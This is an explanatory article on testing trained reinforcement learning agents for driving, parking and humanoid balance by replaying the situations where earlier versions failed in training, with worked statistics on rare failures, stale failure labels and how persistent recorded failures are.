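# Testing trained reinforcement learning agents with their own early-training failures

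## What is being tested, and why does random testing miss rare failures?

Reinforcement learning trains a computer program, called an agent, by trial and error. The agent acts in an environment and receives a number, the reward, after each action. A training algorithm then adjusts the agent to increase the total reward. Such agents drive simulated cars, park simulated vehicles and keep simulated humanoid robots on their feet. They fail constantly when they begin to learn and much less often by the end. This makes the finished agent hard to test, because it may handle a long series of ordinary situations without a mistake and still fail in others.

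Since 2018, a few testing methods have used the record of training, which contains the situations where earlier, weaker versions of the agent failed. A tester can run the finished agent in those situations, use them to train a model that predicts where the agent will fail, or alter them to search for new failures in similar ones.

### A car on generated tracks

In *Testing of Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents with Surrogate Models*, Biagiola and Tonella (2023) trained a car in a simulator called DonkeyCar. The car's policy, the rule by which it chooses an action from what it observes, is a neural network that takes in a 160-by-120-pixel image from a front camera and outputs a steering angle and a throttle setting. An episode is one drive along one track. It succeeds if the car crosses the end line and fails if the car leaves the road.

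The configuration sets an episode's starting situation, which for this car is the shape of the track. Biagiola and Tonella write a track as twelve command-value pairs. For example, (S, 2), (DY, 15.2), (L, 3) lays two units of straight road, then three units of left curve at 15.2 degrees each, 45.6 degrees in all. A generator produces these lists at random, but a track may not cross itself or turn by more than 170 degrees, and it needs at least three curves, one of them of 120 degrees or more. Some of these rules keep the track drivable and others keep it from being trivial, so a crash on a valid track points to a weakness in the driving.

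The car gets a bonus at each waypoint, a small penalty for every time step and for straying from the centre line, and a large penalty for going off the road. Training increases the total reward, but the tester mostly wants to know whether the car failed by going off the road.

While an agent trains, its algorithm usually adds randomness, called exploration noise, to its actions so that it tries things it would not otherwise do. Testers normally switch this noise off. In *Rigorous Agent Evaluation*, the DeepMind paper that the later methods build on, Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2018) trained a simulated humanoid under noise levels ranging from none to a standard deviation of 0.4. For a car in the racing simulator TORCS, they found that taking the policy's most likely action at test time, instead of sampling one, roughly halved the failure rate. Some of the crashes in training therefore come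 from the randomness and would not happen to the same policy without it.

The network keeps changing until training stops, so a different version drives the car in episode 2,000 than in episode 10,000. A checkpoint is a copy of the network saved at one moment in training. The training log lists every episode's configuration and whether the agent passed or failed, and sometimes every observation, action and reward. *DreamTest* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) notes that training produces these records anyway, so using them requires no additional simulator runs. Biagiola and Tonella trained their car for 11,274 episodes. They discarded the first 30%, because a car that is still acting more or less at random will crash on any track, and had 194 training failures left.

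### Two jobs for a tester

Uesato and colleagues distinguish two tasks. In both, the tester chooses a configuration x, runs the agent from it and sees whether it fails. The outcome also depends on random factors in the agent or the environment that the tester can neither see nor set, so the car may fail on a track in one run but not in the next. Each configuration has its own probability of failure, f(x), and the agent's failure rate p is the average of f(x) over the configurations the environment's generator draws.

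The first task, failure search, is to find one configuration in which the agent fails and then stop. Methods are compared by how many episodes or how much time they need. One failure is enough for a developer who wants something to debug, but a failure found by deliberate search can't be used to estimate the failure probability p, because the tester may have picked out a track that the generator would produce only once in a million draws.

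The second task, risk estimation, is to estimate the failure probability p. Uesato and colleagues ask for an estimate within a factor ρ of the true value, with probability at least 1 − δ. With ρ = 3 and a true rate of 1 in 1,000, any estimate between 1 in 3,000 and about 1 in 333 counts as correct. Someone deciding whether to release an agent, or which checkpoint to release, needs this estimate.

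Random testing, also called vanilla Monte Carlo, is the usual method for both. The tester draws configurations from the generator, runs the agent on each and counts the failures. Dividing that count by the number of episodes gives an unbiased estimate of the failure probability p for any agent, but it takes 1/p episodes on average to reach the first failure.

### The arithmetic of a clean test

Suppose the agent fails with probability p in each random episode, independently. The chance that it passes N episodes in a row is

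(1 − p)^N,

which for small p is very nearly e^(−pN). To see what a clean record allows a tester to conclude, set this chance to 5% and solve for p. The natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3, and ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so p comes out at about 3/N. If the true rate were higher than that, fewer than one test in twenty would have come out clean. This is the "rule of three", and Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommended it to surgeons who were reporting series of operations with no deaths. It works well for N above 30.

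The DonkeyCar agent shows that a short run without failures is weak evidence of reliability. Biagiola and Tonella trained it until it had succeeded in all of its last 100 episodes. By the rule of three, 100 episodes without a failure are compatible with a failure rate of up to 3%. The evidence is somewhat weaker than that, because training until a perfect run appears will sometimes stop on a lucky streak. When they tested the trained agent on sets of 100 random tracks, it failed on about one track per set. An agent that fails 1% of the time has about a 37% chance of completing 100 episodes without a failure.

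Some failures are much rarer. Uesato and colleagues trained five humanoid agents to stand without falling. Random testing took an average of 60,000 episodes to find a fall by the least reliable agent, 110,000 for the middle one and 180,000 for the best, so p = 1/110,000 for the middle agent. The table gives the chance that a random test of that agent finds no failures, and the upper bound on p that a tester could then justify.

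| Random episodes (N) | Chance of seeing no failure | 95% upper bound after a clean test |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 99.1% | 1 in 333 |
| 10,000 | 91.3% | 1 in 3,333 |
| 100,000 | 40.3% | 1 in 33,333 |
| 300,000 | 6.5% | 1 in 100,000 |
| 330,000 | 5.0% | 1 in 110,000 |

Training this agent took fewer than 300,000 episodes. A tester who ran that many again would still have about a 1 in 15 chance of seeing no failures (19% for the best of the five agents). Few people test for as long as they train, and with a more usual 10,000 episodes, the tester would see no failures in nine tests out of ten. Uesato and colleagues estimate that random testing would take 77 hours on average to find the middle agent's first failure.

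(Their appendix makes the case look stronger than it is. It gives the chance of missing every failure in 2/p episodes as more than 50%, but by the formula printed just before, the chance is e^(−2), or 13.5%. More than half of tests come out clean only when N is below about 0.7/p.)

Not every finished agent fails rarely. Xu and colleagues reran three agents on thousands of configurations from their training logs. The parking agent failed on 1.4%, a humanoid on 6.6% and a DonkeyCar agent on 12.8%. At those rates, 50 random configurations should contain about one, three and six failures. Random testing found fewer than one in 50 for parking and at most four for the humanoid, about as expected, but it also found fewer than one for DonkeyCar. Perhaps the logged tracks were harder than the ones the generator drew for the test. A failure rate and a bound of 3/N apply only to a particular distribution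 of configurations, so the bound may not hold for a road unlike the ones in the test.

Estimating the failure probability p takes more episodes than finding one failure. The relative error of a random estimate is about 1 divided by the square root of the number of failures seen, so a standard error of 10% takes a hundred failures, which for the humanoid means 11 million episodes. Uesato and colleagues needed about 510,000 random episodes to estimate p to within a factor of three 95% of the time. At a failure rate of 1 in 110,000, that many episodes produce between four and five failures on average, but roughly one test in twenty produces one or none, which puts the estimate below a third of the true value.

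The same shortage of failures makes it hard to choose between checkpoints. Uesato and colleagues compared 50 copies of a humanoid agent from different points in training. During random evaluation, 36 of them never failed, so the test could not distinguish between them. Choosing the latest copy would have been a poor substitute, because the agents did not become steadily more reliable with training. To learn the actual ranking, the researchers ran 160,000 episodes on each copy, 8 million in total, which took 231 CPU-days, and two copies still had no failures.

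The same calculation gives larger numbers for road vehicles. In *Driving to Safety*, a RAND Corporation study, Kalra and Paddock concluded that test-driving alone cannot supply enough evidence of safety, because demonstrating reliability in terms of deaths and injuries would take hundreds of millions of miles and sometimes hundreds of billions. *The Problem with Test Driving Autonomous Vehicles*, an article on the study, reports that it would take 275 million miles without a fatality to show, with 95% confidence, a rate no worse than 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. This figure follows from the rule of three, since 3 divided by 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles is about 275 million miles.

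### Why the average score looks fine

Whether one failure in 110,000 attempts is acceptable depends on how much harm a failure does. That rate is surely good enough for a simulated humanoid, but Uesato and colleagues imagine a car company for which a single at-fault accident outweighs the benefit of 100 million miles of faultless driving. Its cars would do more good than harm only if they caused fewer than one accident per 100 million miles. The threshold is realistic, since American drivers have a fatal crash about once in 100 million miles, according to *Accelerated Evaluation of Automated Vehicles Using Piecewise Mixture Models* (2017).

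Suppose a car scores 1 for each clean mile and −100 million for each crash, and it crashes once in 10 million miles. Its true average is 1 − 10 = −9 per mile, so the company should keep it off the road. In about 90% of million-mile tests, the car doesn't crash and averages +1 per mile, the same as a flawless car. In most of the others, it crashes once and averages −99. The average over many tests is −9, but almost no single test comes near that number, and the company will probably run only one.

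Statisticians call a loss like this heavy-tailed: rare, enormous values make up most of the average. The usual reason for trusting a sample average is that it settles down quickly, and that holds only when no single outcome can be very large. Hoeffding's inequality makes the condition exact. If every loss lies between 0 and a, then

n ≥ a² ln(1/δ) / (2ε²)

independent episodes are enough to ensure, with probability 1 − δ, that the true average loss exceeds the sample average by no more than ε. With a = 1, ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, about 150 episodes will do. With a crash cost of a = 100 million the requirement grows by a factor of a², or 10^16. That is a worst-case guarantee and nobody would literally need so many trips. A company that only wanted to show that its crash rate is below 1 in 100 million could do it with 300 million clean miles. Uesato and colleagues speak of "at least" 100 million,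 which is a floor: a car exactly at the break-even rate would get through that distance without a crash 37% of the time.

Rare failures almost never appear in random training episodes, just as they almost never appear in random tests, so the learning algorithm gets little signal to reduce them. Uesato and colleagues use this to explain why the reliability of their humanoid checkpoints rose and fell, even though an agent's average reward usually climbs during training.

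### Where to look

Running more episodes can help find rare failures, but it is slow, since a single run can take tens of seconds in a simulator and far longer with a physical machine. Trying every configuration is impossible. The humanoid in Biagiola and Tonella's experiments starts from 47 joint positions and velocities, and ten settings for each would make 10^47 starting configurations. *"Curse of rarity" for autonomous vehicles* (2022) identifies the combination of rare dangerous events and an environment with very many dimensions as the root of the difficulty in making self-driving cars safe.

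A tester who knew which configurations were dangerous would need far fewer episodes. For example, if a car always crashes on one track in a thousand and never on the rest, a random search needs a thousand drives on average to find a crash, while a tester with a list of the bad tracks needs one. Learning such a list from the finished agent's failures is circular, because the tester would first have to find them. Finding ten failures of the middle humanoid agent would take about 1.1 million random episodes, roughly four times as many as its training.

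Uesato and colleagues used failures from earlier in the agent's training. They observed that agents at an earlier stage typically "fail more often but in related ways". For example, a half-trained car may go off the road at one in five tight bends that follow a long straight, and the finished car at one in five thousand. If the bend causes both to fail, the half-trained car's crashes reveal the tracks where the finished car can fail a thousand times faster, and those crashes are already in the training log. The argument holds as long as both agents fail in the same places, even if their failure rates are entirely different.

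The idea depends on early failures resembling late ones, and they may not. Some training crashes come from exploration noise, and others from mistakes that the agent later unlearned completely. The agent may also have learned to handle the tracks on which it once crashed while staying weak on similar ones. Uesato and colleagues first tested the idea on the racing car and the humanoid, and how closely early failures resemble late ones has turned out to vary a good deal between agents.

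## How are an agent's recorded training failures replayed against it?

The simplest way to use a training log is failure replay, in which testers put the trained agent back into each configuration where an earlier version failed and see whether it fails again. This requires only the log and a simulator that can start an episode from a given configuration, with no model of the agent. Many simulators generate the starting configuration themselves, and Biagiola and Tonella had to modify all three of theirs (a car park, a humanoid and the DonkeyCar track) to accept one as input.

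### What to log

A tester needs four facts about each training episode: its configuration, its outcome, the training step when it took place, and the amount of exploration noise in the agent's actions. In the car park, where a car has to reach a given one of 20 spots, a complete configuration might be target spot 20, heading 0.0, other cars in spots 3, 5, 6, 8 and 13, and a start at (0, 0).

The log should keep these values unrounded. Biagiola and Tonella's humanoid starts with every joint position and velocity within 0.03 of a reference pose. Rounding to two decimal places would leave only seven possible values for each, so a replay would start the humanoid in a slightly different pose from its starting pose in the failed episode.

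The tester should judge the outcome by their own definition of failure, whatever the reward was. Xu and colleagues count a parking episode as failed if the car hits something or never parks. Recording which of these happened is useful because a developer would fix them in different ways.

The log is small. For DonkeyCar, each episode takes 27 numbers (24 for the track, three for the rest), so the log of the whole training run fits in a small spreadsheet. Some later methods need a much larger log that includes every observation, action and reward. A single image from the car's camera holds 57,600 numbers, about as many as the smaller log uses for 2,100 episodes.

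### Which failures to run first

A long training run can leave thousands of failures, and some of them are much better leads than others. Uesato and colleagues started with failures from the least noisy actors and took the most recent first. (Actors are copies of the agent that gather training episodes in parallel, and each can have its own noise level.)

Heavy noise may be the only reason for a failure, and versions of the agent from late in training are closest to the finished one. Uesato and colleagues also tried ignoring the noise level, which worked slightly worse.

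Sorting the failures from most to least recent has much the same effect as Biagiola and Tonella's rule of discarding the first 30% of training. Crashes from when the car was still acting at random come last, and nobody has to choose a cut-off. The order matters only if the tester might stop before running every case.

### Why one run per case is too few

Let q be the finished agent's failure probability f(x) for one recorded configuration. If the simulator is deterministic and the agent acts without noise, q is either 0 or 1, and a single run shows which. This is why Biagiola and Tonella could run each parking configuration once. Their humanoid and DonkeyCar simulators are not deterministic, so q can lie anywhere between 0 and 1.

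By the same arithmetic as for a clean random test, the chance of seeing at least one failure in k independent runs is

1 − (1 − q)^k.

| Chance of failure per run (q) | 1 run | 3 runs | 10 runs | 30 runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 87.5% | 99.9% | nearly 100% |
| 20% | 20% | 48.8% | 89.3% | 99.9% |
| 10% | 10% | 27.1% | 65.1% | 95.8% |
| 1% | 1% | 3.0% | 9.6% | 26.0% |

If the car leaves a certain track one time in ten, a single replay of that track has a 90% chance of missing the problem, and the tester needs 29 runs for a 95% chance of catching it. The same 95% chance takes five runs if the failure probability q is 50% and 299 if q is 1%, or about 3/q runs by the rule of three. Replaying all 194 of the DonkeyCar agent's training failures 29 times each would take 5,626 episodes, half as many as the training itself.

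Whether that much testing is worthwhile depends on what the tester wants. Suppose there are 100 recorded failures, and the agent now always handles 90 of them but still fails half the time on each of the other ten. Running every case once will reveal five of those ten on average and miss the rest, which is a poor result for a developer who wants the full list.

However, if the tester has no reason to prefer one case to another, the quickest way to find a first failure is to run every case once before repeating any. An untried case has a 5% chance of failing. A case that has passed once has only a 2.6% chance of failing on its second run, because the pass makes it more likely to be one of the 90 that never fail.

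Uesato and colleagues prove that if a tester knew the probability q that the agent fails on each configuration, the fastest way to find a failure would be to run the configuration with the highest q repeatedly, which takes 1/q episodes on average. In practice q is unknown, but the proof gives a reason to rerun any configuration as soon as it fails in replay. That configuration is now the most promising one to test, and a few more runs will show whether the agent fails there nearly always or only occasionally.

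A tester who repeats runs also has to decide what counts as a failing configuration. Biagiola and Tonella ran each humanoid and DonkeyCar case ten times and counted a failure only if the agent failed in more than half of the runs. This is reasonable for comparing search methods, which was their purpose, but too lenient for a safety test. By this rule, a track on which the car has a 30% chance of crashing would count as a failure only about 5% of the time. Xu and colleagues ran each configuration only once, and they acknowledge that single-run results are noisy.

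### When to stop, and what to do when the list runs out

In failure search, the tester stops at the first failure. To compile a list of persistent failures, the tester has to run every case k times.

When an agent passed every recorded failure case, Uesato and colleagues switched to random testing. Replay alone may never find a failure, but random testing eventually finds one if the agent can fail on some of the generator's configurations.

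Trying replay first costs little even if it fails. Let m be the number of replay episodes needed to get through the list and s the chance that one of them ends in failure. The expected cost of replay followed by random testing is then at most

m + (1 − s)/p,

where p is the agent's failure rate on random configurations. Random testing alone costs 1/p on average, so replay is worth trying first whenever s is greater than m × p. For the middle humanoid agent, with p = 1/110,000, a list of 10,000 cases is worth running if it has a better than 9% chance of containing a failure. That is a low bar. In the worst case, the tester spends 120,000 episodes where 110,000 would have done.

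Replays in which the agent does not fail should not count toward N in the rule of three for random tests. N is the number of episodes drawn from the environment's generator, and recorded failures are a very unrepresentative sample of those episodes.

### Two things that failure replay is not

In failure replay, the tester recreates the failure's starting situation and the finished agent chooses its own actions. With a full step-by-step log, the tester could instead feed the old actions back into the simulator. If the simulator is deterministic, this reproduces the original crash exactly, which can help a developer see what went wrong. But it doesn't show whether the finished agent would crash, because that agent isn't choosing the actions. If the simulator has any randomness, the old steering commands will soon stop fitting the car's position on the road.

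A test can also replay actions up to a dangerous moment and then hand control to the agent. Biagiola and Tonella describe a method of this kind by Tappler and colleagues, which doesn't need a training log. A search program tries actions until it finds a sequence that solves the task, backtracking whenever it reaches an unsafe state, one in which the episode ends in failure. Some states along the way, which Tappler and colleagues call boundary states, can lead either to an unsafe state or to one where the episode continues. Each test plays the solution's actions up to a boundary state, and then the agent takes over.

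A test that starts an agent from an unusual state may put it in a position it would never reach through its own choices. A failure there shows that the agent can't recover, but it may never need to. Failure replay starts where ordinary episodes start, so the agent can produce any failure found this way unaided.

Experience replay has a similar name to failure replay but is part of training. The learning algorithm stores individual steps (what the agent observed, what it did, what reward it got and what came next) and repeatedly draws on them to update the network. Prioritized experience replay, a common variant, draws more often on steps whose outcome the network predicted badly. Failure replay doesn't update the network. An agent can go through both. Xu and colleagues' parking agent learned with a form of experience replay, and they later reran it on its recorded failures.

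### The first results

Uesato and colleagues described failure replay in December 2018 as the "prioritized replay adversary". They use "adversary" for any procedure that picks configurations in search of a failure, including random testing. They included replay mainly as a stronger baseline to compare with the failure predictor they were proposing.

Uesato and colleagues tested the method on two tasks, with five separately trained agents for each. One task uses a humanoid with 21 degrees of freedom in MuJoCo, a widely used physics simulator. Each episode starts from a standing pose, drawn at random from a fixed distribution of joint positions, and the agent fails if the humanoid falls. They trained the humanoid agents with D4PG, an algorithm for continuous actions such as the forces at the joints.

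In the Driving task, the agent controls a car in TORCS. The configuration is the shape of the track, and any collision with a wall counts as a failure. Uesato and colleagues trained this agent with an actor-critic method, in which one part of the network chooses actions and another estimates how much reward will follow.

The table gives the number of episodes it took to find a first failure.

| Task | Method | Minimum | Median | Maximum |
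|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humanoid | Random testing | 60,000 | 110,000 | 180,000 |
| Humanoid | Failure replay | 9,000 | 10,000 | 220,000 |
| Driving | Random testing | 200 | 1,000 | 2,700 |
| Driving | Failure replay | none found | none found | none found |

Replaying recorded failures instead of starting from random poses cut the median number of episodes needed to make the humanoid fall by a factor of 11. At the same pace per episode, a 77-hour search would take seven hours. The recorded failures still rarely caused a fall, and even the three quickest replay searches took between 9,000 and 10,000 episodes each to find one. In the median case, the predictor that Uesato and colleagues trained on the same kind of log needed about 300 times fewer episodes than replay.

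The choice of agents probably made replay look worse than it would against an ordinary finished agent. Uesato and colleagues used the predictor to pick each humanoid's most reliable checkpoint, and tested that instead of the last one. When they compared 50 checkpoints from one training run, the last one failed about once in 50,000 episodes, roughly twice as often as the middle agent in the table. Failures are harder for every method to find in a more reliable agent, but this selection may have hurt replay in particular, because a predictor trained on recorded failures favours checkpoints that do well in similar situations.

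### A humanoid that had learned the whole list

Replay found no failures in one of the five humanoid agents. In a workshop version of the paper, Uesato and colleagues explain that an agent may learn to handle every situation in which it failed during training and still fail in others. Random testing and the failure predictor both found other starting poses from which this agent fell. The maximum of 220,000 episodes presumably comes from this agent, and it is more than random testing needed for even the most reliable of the five.

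This shouldn't be surprising, because the recorded failures are training data. Each fall reduced the agent's reward, and the algorithm adjusted the network in response. If the finished agent passes every recorded case, training has fixed those failures, and any remaining weaknesses must be in other situations. Running each case more times won't help if q really is zero for everything on the list. Replay can't find a new failure, so Xu and colleagues describe it as measuring "rediscovery rather than discovery".

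### A car that had trained on harder tracks

Replay failed on all five Driving agents for a different reason. The agents had trained on harder tracks than the ones in the test. Uesato and colleagues wanted failures on the test tracks, so they could only use recorded crashes on tracks that the test generator might also have produced. Fewer than 20 crashes qualified, and replaying them never made the finished agent crash.

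The lists of recorded tracks were far too short to show whether early crashes help predict late ones. If each of 20 recorded tracks still made the car crash 5% of the time, which is 50 times the middle agent's rate on random tracks, the car would get through all 20 without a crash in 36% of tests. Twenty clean runs are compatible with a crash rate of up to about 14% per track. Even if all five agents had 20 usable tracks each, 100 clean runs would only show that the rate is below about 3%, which is 30 times the rate on random tracks.

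The aim was to find failures on tracks the car was supposed to handle, so the tester did not replay the harder tracks, though the car might well have crashed on some of them. Biagiola and Tonella avoid this problem by applying the same validity rules to tracks in training and testing, so every recorded failure is also a valid test case.

Developers often make training harder than the real task because this tends to produce more robust agents. To use failure replay as well, they could mark each log entry as inside or outside the test distribution, and reserve some training episodes for ordinary configurations so that the list of usable failures isn't nearly empty.

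Random testing took little effort on Driving, so replay's failure there did little harm. The middle agent of the five crashed after about 1,000 random tracks. But a tester who used only replay would have seen no crashes from any of them, including one that hit a wall about once in every 200 random tracks.

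## How many of its training failures does the finished agent still make?

Each pass or fail in a training log describes the agent as it was at that point in training. The label is stale if the finished agent would get the opposite result in the same configuration. A tester who replays only the recorded failures wastes runs on the stale ones and misses configurations that the agent passed in training but would now fail.

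Xu and colleagues measured both kinds of staleness. They took configurations from the training logs of their parking, humanoid and DonkeyCar agents, ran the finished agent once from each, and compared the result with the outcome in the log. Earlier evaluations of failure predictors had assumed that the logged outcomes were correct.

### The re-execution experiment

Xu and colleagues randomly split each log into 80% for training a predictor and 20% for testing it, and did this ten times. They then reran configurations from the test portions. Ten random test portions should together cover about 89% of a log (1 − 0.8^10). The reruns cover 89% of each log, so the rerun configurations are probably close to a random sample.

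| | Parking | Humanoid | DonkeyCar |
|---|---|---|---|
| Episodes in the log | 5,099 | 12,000 | 5,779 |
| Configurations run again | 4,547 | 10,658 | 5,162 |
| Failures that became passes | 71 | 439 | 227 |
| Passes that became failures | 20 | 406 | 291 |
| Failure rate in the log | 2.6% | 7.0% | 11.5% |
| Failure rate of the finished agent | 1.4% | 6.6% | 12.8% |
| Share of recorded failures that persist | about 40% | about 41% | about 62% |
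| Share of recorded passes that now fail | about 0.5% | about 4% | about 6% |
| Share of the finished agent's failures that replay finds | about 70% | about 43% | about 56% |

The last three rows are approximate figures calculated from the rounded failure rates, and Xu and colleagues do not state them. For parking, 2.6% of 4,547 is about 118 recorded failures. The finished agent now passes 71 of these and still fails about 47, or 40%. It also fails 20 cases recorded as passes, for a total of about 67 failures. Replaying the recorded failures would find about 47 of them.

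Xu and colleagues report that 2.0%, 7.9% and 10.0% of the labels changed. These percentages are low because most configurations pass both times, but among the parking agent's recorded failures, three in five labels are out of date.

Replay is still an efficient way to find failures. The parking agent fails in about 40% of replays of a recorded failure, and in about 0.45% of runs from a recorded pass. For the other two agents, replaying a recorded failure is about ten times as likely to produce a failure as replaying a recorded pass.

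Replaying the training failures misses 30% of the parking agent's failures, 44% of the DonkeyCar agent's and 57% of the humanoid's, even counting only configurations in the log. Finding the humanoid's other 406 failures would require rerunning about 9,900 configurations recorded as passes, which would take nearly as much work as rerunning everything.

### How much of this is chance?

These figures come from single runs, and in a simulator with any randomness, even an unchanged agent would produce different outcomes the second time. If a configuration has failure probability q, the agent fails the first run and passes the second with probability q(1 − q), and the reverse is equally likely. So an unchanged agent should switch from fail to pass about as often as from pass to fail, and the two counts should differ by around the square root of their sum.

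For the humanoid, the difference is 33, against about 29 (the square root of 845) expected by chance, so its changed labels look like those of one agent run twice. They would also look like this if training had fixed some poses and broken about as many others. For parking, the difference is 51, against about 10 expected by chance, so that agent did improve. For DonkeyCar, it is 64, against 23, but in the wrong direction. The finished car crashes more often on these tracks than the versions that drove them in training, although exploration noise should have made those versions look worse.

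Chance also affects what a persistence rate of 41% means. At one extreme, the humanoid always falls from 41% of the recorded poses and never from the others. At the other, it has a 41% chance of falling from each pose. A single run per pose would give about the same count in both cases, and a tester would find a first failure equally fast. But a developer who wants a list of persistent failures needs to know which case is closer to the truth. With ten runs per pose, 59% of the poses would pass every run in the first case, compared with about one in 200 in the second.

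Some of the humanoid's 406 new failures may be equally old, because the agent may always have had a moderate chance of falling from those poses and been lucky not to fall in training.

### More reliable agents repeat fewer failures

Biagiola and Tonella also replayed their agents' training failures, leaving out those from the first 30% of training. Replay produced an average of 31 failing configurations per run for parking, 13 for DonkeyCar and one for the humanoid. The other methods in their experiments tried 100 configurations per run. If replay also tried 100, the finished agents still failed on about 31%, 13% and 1% of the replayed configurations, all lower than the rates for Xu and colleagues' agents.

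Part of the gap comes from Biagiola and Tonella's stricter definition of failure, which requires the humanoid or the car to fail in more than half of ten runs. If a humanoid had a 41% chance of falling from every recorded pose, only about 18% of the poses would count as failures. That is still far above 1%, so the agents must also differ. Biagiola and Tonella report that their humanoid's performance dropped after the initial phase of training. If it later recovered completely, most of the failures from that period would have stopped recurring at the same time.

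A second humanoid, trained on a narrower range of starting poses, shows this more clearly. It failed in 318 of the roughly 800 episodes in the last 70% of its training. By the end it had succeeded 100 times in a row, and when those failures were replayed, it fell from only about one pose per run.

A log can be useful even when the persistence rate is low. Uesato and colleagues needed about 10,000 replays to make their median humanoid fall once, a rate far below 41%, but random testing needed 110,000 episodes. A fairer measure of the log's usefulness is the agent's failure rate on recorded failures divided by its failure rate on ordinary configurations.

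| Agent | Failure rate, ordinary configurations | Failure rate, recorded failures | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parking, Xu and colleagues | 1.4% | 40% | about 28 |
| Humanoid, Xu and colleagues | 6.6% | 41% | about 6 |
| DonkeyCar, Xu and colleagues | 12.8% | 62% | about 5 |
| Parking, Biagiola and Tonella | about 1% | about 31% | about 31 |
| Humanoid, Biagiola and Tonella | about 1% | about 1% | about 1 |
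| DonkeyCar, Biagiola and Tonella | about 1% | about 13% | about 13 |
| Humanoid, Uesato and colleagues | 0.0009% | 0.01% | 11 |

An "ordinary" configuration is any configuration in the log for Xu and colleagues' agents, and a random one for the others. The ratios in Biagiola and Tonella's rows are calculated from rounded averages, so they could be well off. Even so, in six of the seven rows a recorded failure is at least five times as likely as an ordinary configuration to make the finished agent fail, although the agents' overall failure rates differ by a factor of more than 10,000. A high failure rate limits how high the ratio can be. The DonkeyCar agent, with a 12.8% failure rate, could not exceed 8 even if every recorded failure persisted.

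### Hard situations and impossible ones

Some configurations are hard for any agent. In *Reusable Test Suites for Reinforcement Learning*, Betten, Mazouni and colleagues (2025) measured how much separately trained agents share their failures. They trained more than 100 policies on each of four small versions of Atari games. For each game, they used the testing tool MDPFuzz to collect at least 20,000 states from which the best policy lost within ten steps. They then ran 20 other strong policies from a selection of these states.

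The other policies also lost within ten steps in 24% of cases in Breakout, 42% in Asterix, 50% in Seaquest and 88% in Space Invaders. These policies share only the game and the training method, so most of the difficulty in Space Invaders must lie in the states themselves. In Breakout, most of the failures were specific to the policy the tool had targeted. An early and a late version of one agent should have more in common than two separately trained agents, but how many failures they share probably also depends on the task.

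Other configurations may be impossible, in which case failing them isn't evidence of a weakness in the agent. Betten and colleagues count a state as solvable if at least one policy has passed it. By this test, 89% of the failures in Seaquest were solvable, 74% in Asterix, 63% in Breakout and only 38% in Space Invaders. They suspect that many of the rest were impossible, but repeated failures don't prove this, since all the policies may share a weakness.

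The proof also requires every policy to face exactly the same test, so Betten and colleagues store the simulator's random numbers with each state. Otherwise, one policy might pass because an enemy happened to move out of the way.

Uesato and colleagues made sure in advance that their humanoid's starting poses were possible by taking them from the recorded movements of a separately trained agent. They left out the first ten seconds of each recording and every recording that ended in a fall. Biagiola and Tonella checked after testing whether their failing configurations were possible to pass. They resumed training their three agents on those configurations, and each agent learned to pass all of them. This check is convincing, but it requires extra training.

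Using checkpoints to check whether a failure is solvable takes less compute. A recorded failure that the finished agent now passes needs no check, because the agent has shown that it is solvable. For the persistent failures, the tester can run other checkpoints from the same configurations, and one pass shows that a configuration is solvable if the pass wasn't luck. This is worth doing before debugging, because impossible configurations make up a larger share of the persistent failures as the agent learns to pass the others.

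### Why a failure disappears

A training failure may disappear because exploration noise caused it or because the agent has since learned to avoid it. The log alone is not enough to distinguish these cases, so the tester takes a checkpoint from around the time of the failure and runs it several times from the recorded configuration without exploration noise. If the checkpoint passes every time, noise probably caused the failure. If it still fails and the finished agent passes, the agent has learned to avoid the failure.

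Whether a failure came from the agent's own decisions or from a random action affects how useful it is for finding other failures. If a half-trained car crashed by itself, the track was hard for that car and similar tracks may still be hard for the finished one, but if a random jerk of the steering wheel caused the crash, the track may be easy.

Xu and colleagues count both kinds together, so the 71 parking failures that became passes may include some that were never weaknesses of the agent.

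### Why passes turn into failures

One neural network handles every configuration, so an update that improves how the car drives on sharp bends also changes how it drives elsewhere. An agent can therefore lose an ability it had earlier in training, which researchers call forgetting.

The best evidence of forgetting in Xu and colleagues' experiment is the 20 parking configurations that went from pass to fail. Biagiola and Tonella treat the parking simulator as deterministic, so randomness in the simulator should not explain these failures. Either the agent forgot how to park from those positions, or the earlier version passed only because of a lucky exploratory action. Each of the 291 DonkeyCar tracks is weaker evidence because that simulator is random, but the car's overall failure rate also went up.

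Forgetting may also explain the uneven reliability of Uesato and colleagues' 50 humanoid checkpoints. The checkpoints are spaced 70,000 training steps apart, from step 500,000 almost to the end of training at step 4 million.

Some of the unevenness may be measurement error. If all 50 checkpoints fell once in 50,000 episodes on average, each would fall only about three times in its 160,000 test episodes, and about two of the 50 would not fall at all, which matches the two that didn't. But some of the differences were real, because the checkpoint selected using Uesato and colleagues' failure predictor was more than three times as reliable as the one selected using random testing.

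The choice of checkpoint affects which labels are stale. If a developer releases a checkpoint from the middle of training, some of the log comes from later versions of the agent, and the released agent may still make the failures recorded after that point. If the developer switches to another checkpoint, they have to compile the list of persistent failures again.

### Which part of training to keep

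Failures from the start of training, when the agent fails everywhere, are a random sample of configurations. Replaying them is no better than random testing, so their ratio in the table above is 1. Later failures are more informative, but there are fewer of them, so a tester has to decide how much of the early log to discard.

Uesato and colleagues left out the earliest training episodes when they trained their predictors. For the humanoid, they kept the last 200,000 of about 275,000 episodes, dropping the first 27%. For Driving, they kept the last 150,000. Each Driving agent trained for about 270,000 episodes in a group of five, so they dropped the first 44% if they counted each agent's episodes separately.

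Biagiola and Tonella used their 30% cut-off only for failures to replay or to start a search from. For their predictors, they tried nine cut-offs from 5% to 80% and picked the best for each agent, which was 50% for parking, 30% for DonkeyCar and 10% for the humanoid. These cut-offs are a poor guide to how long early failures remain useful, because Biagiola and Tonella chose them by testing each predictor on a sample of logged episodes with their original labels. That sample left out only the first 5% of training, so a predictor could score well by predicting failures that the finished agent no longer makes.

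Xu and colleagues do not say which part of training their logs cover. Their humanoid log has 12,000 episodes, while Biagiola and Tonella's humanoid trained for only 6,965, so their log must come from a different run. The DonkeyCar logs also have different failure rates, about 2.5% in the episodes Biagiola and Tonella kept and 11.5% in Xu and colleagues' log.

Judging by the failure rates, Xu and colleagues' logs seem to contain little of the early stage when an agent fails most of the time. The parking agent failed less than twice as often in its log as when finished, the humanoid about equally often, and the car slightly less often. Their persistence rates of 40% to 62% therefore describe failures by agents that were already about as good as the finished ones. Failures by a much weaker version may persist far less often.

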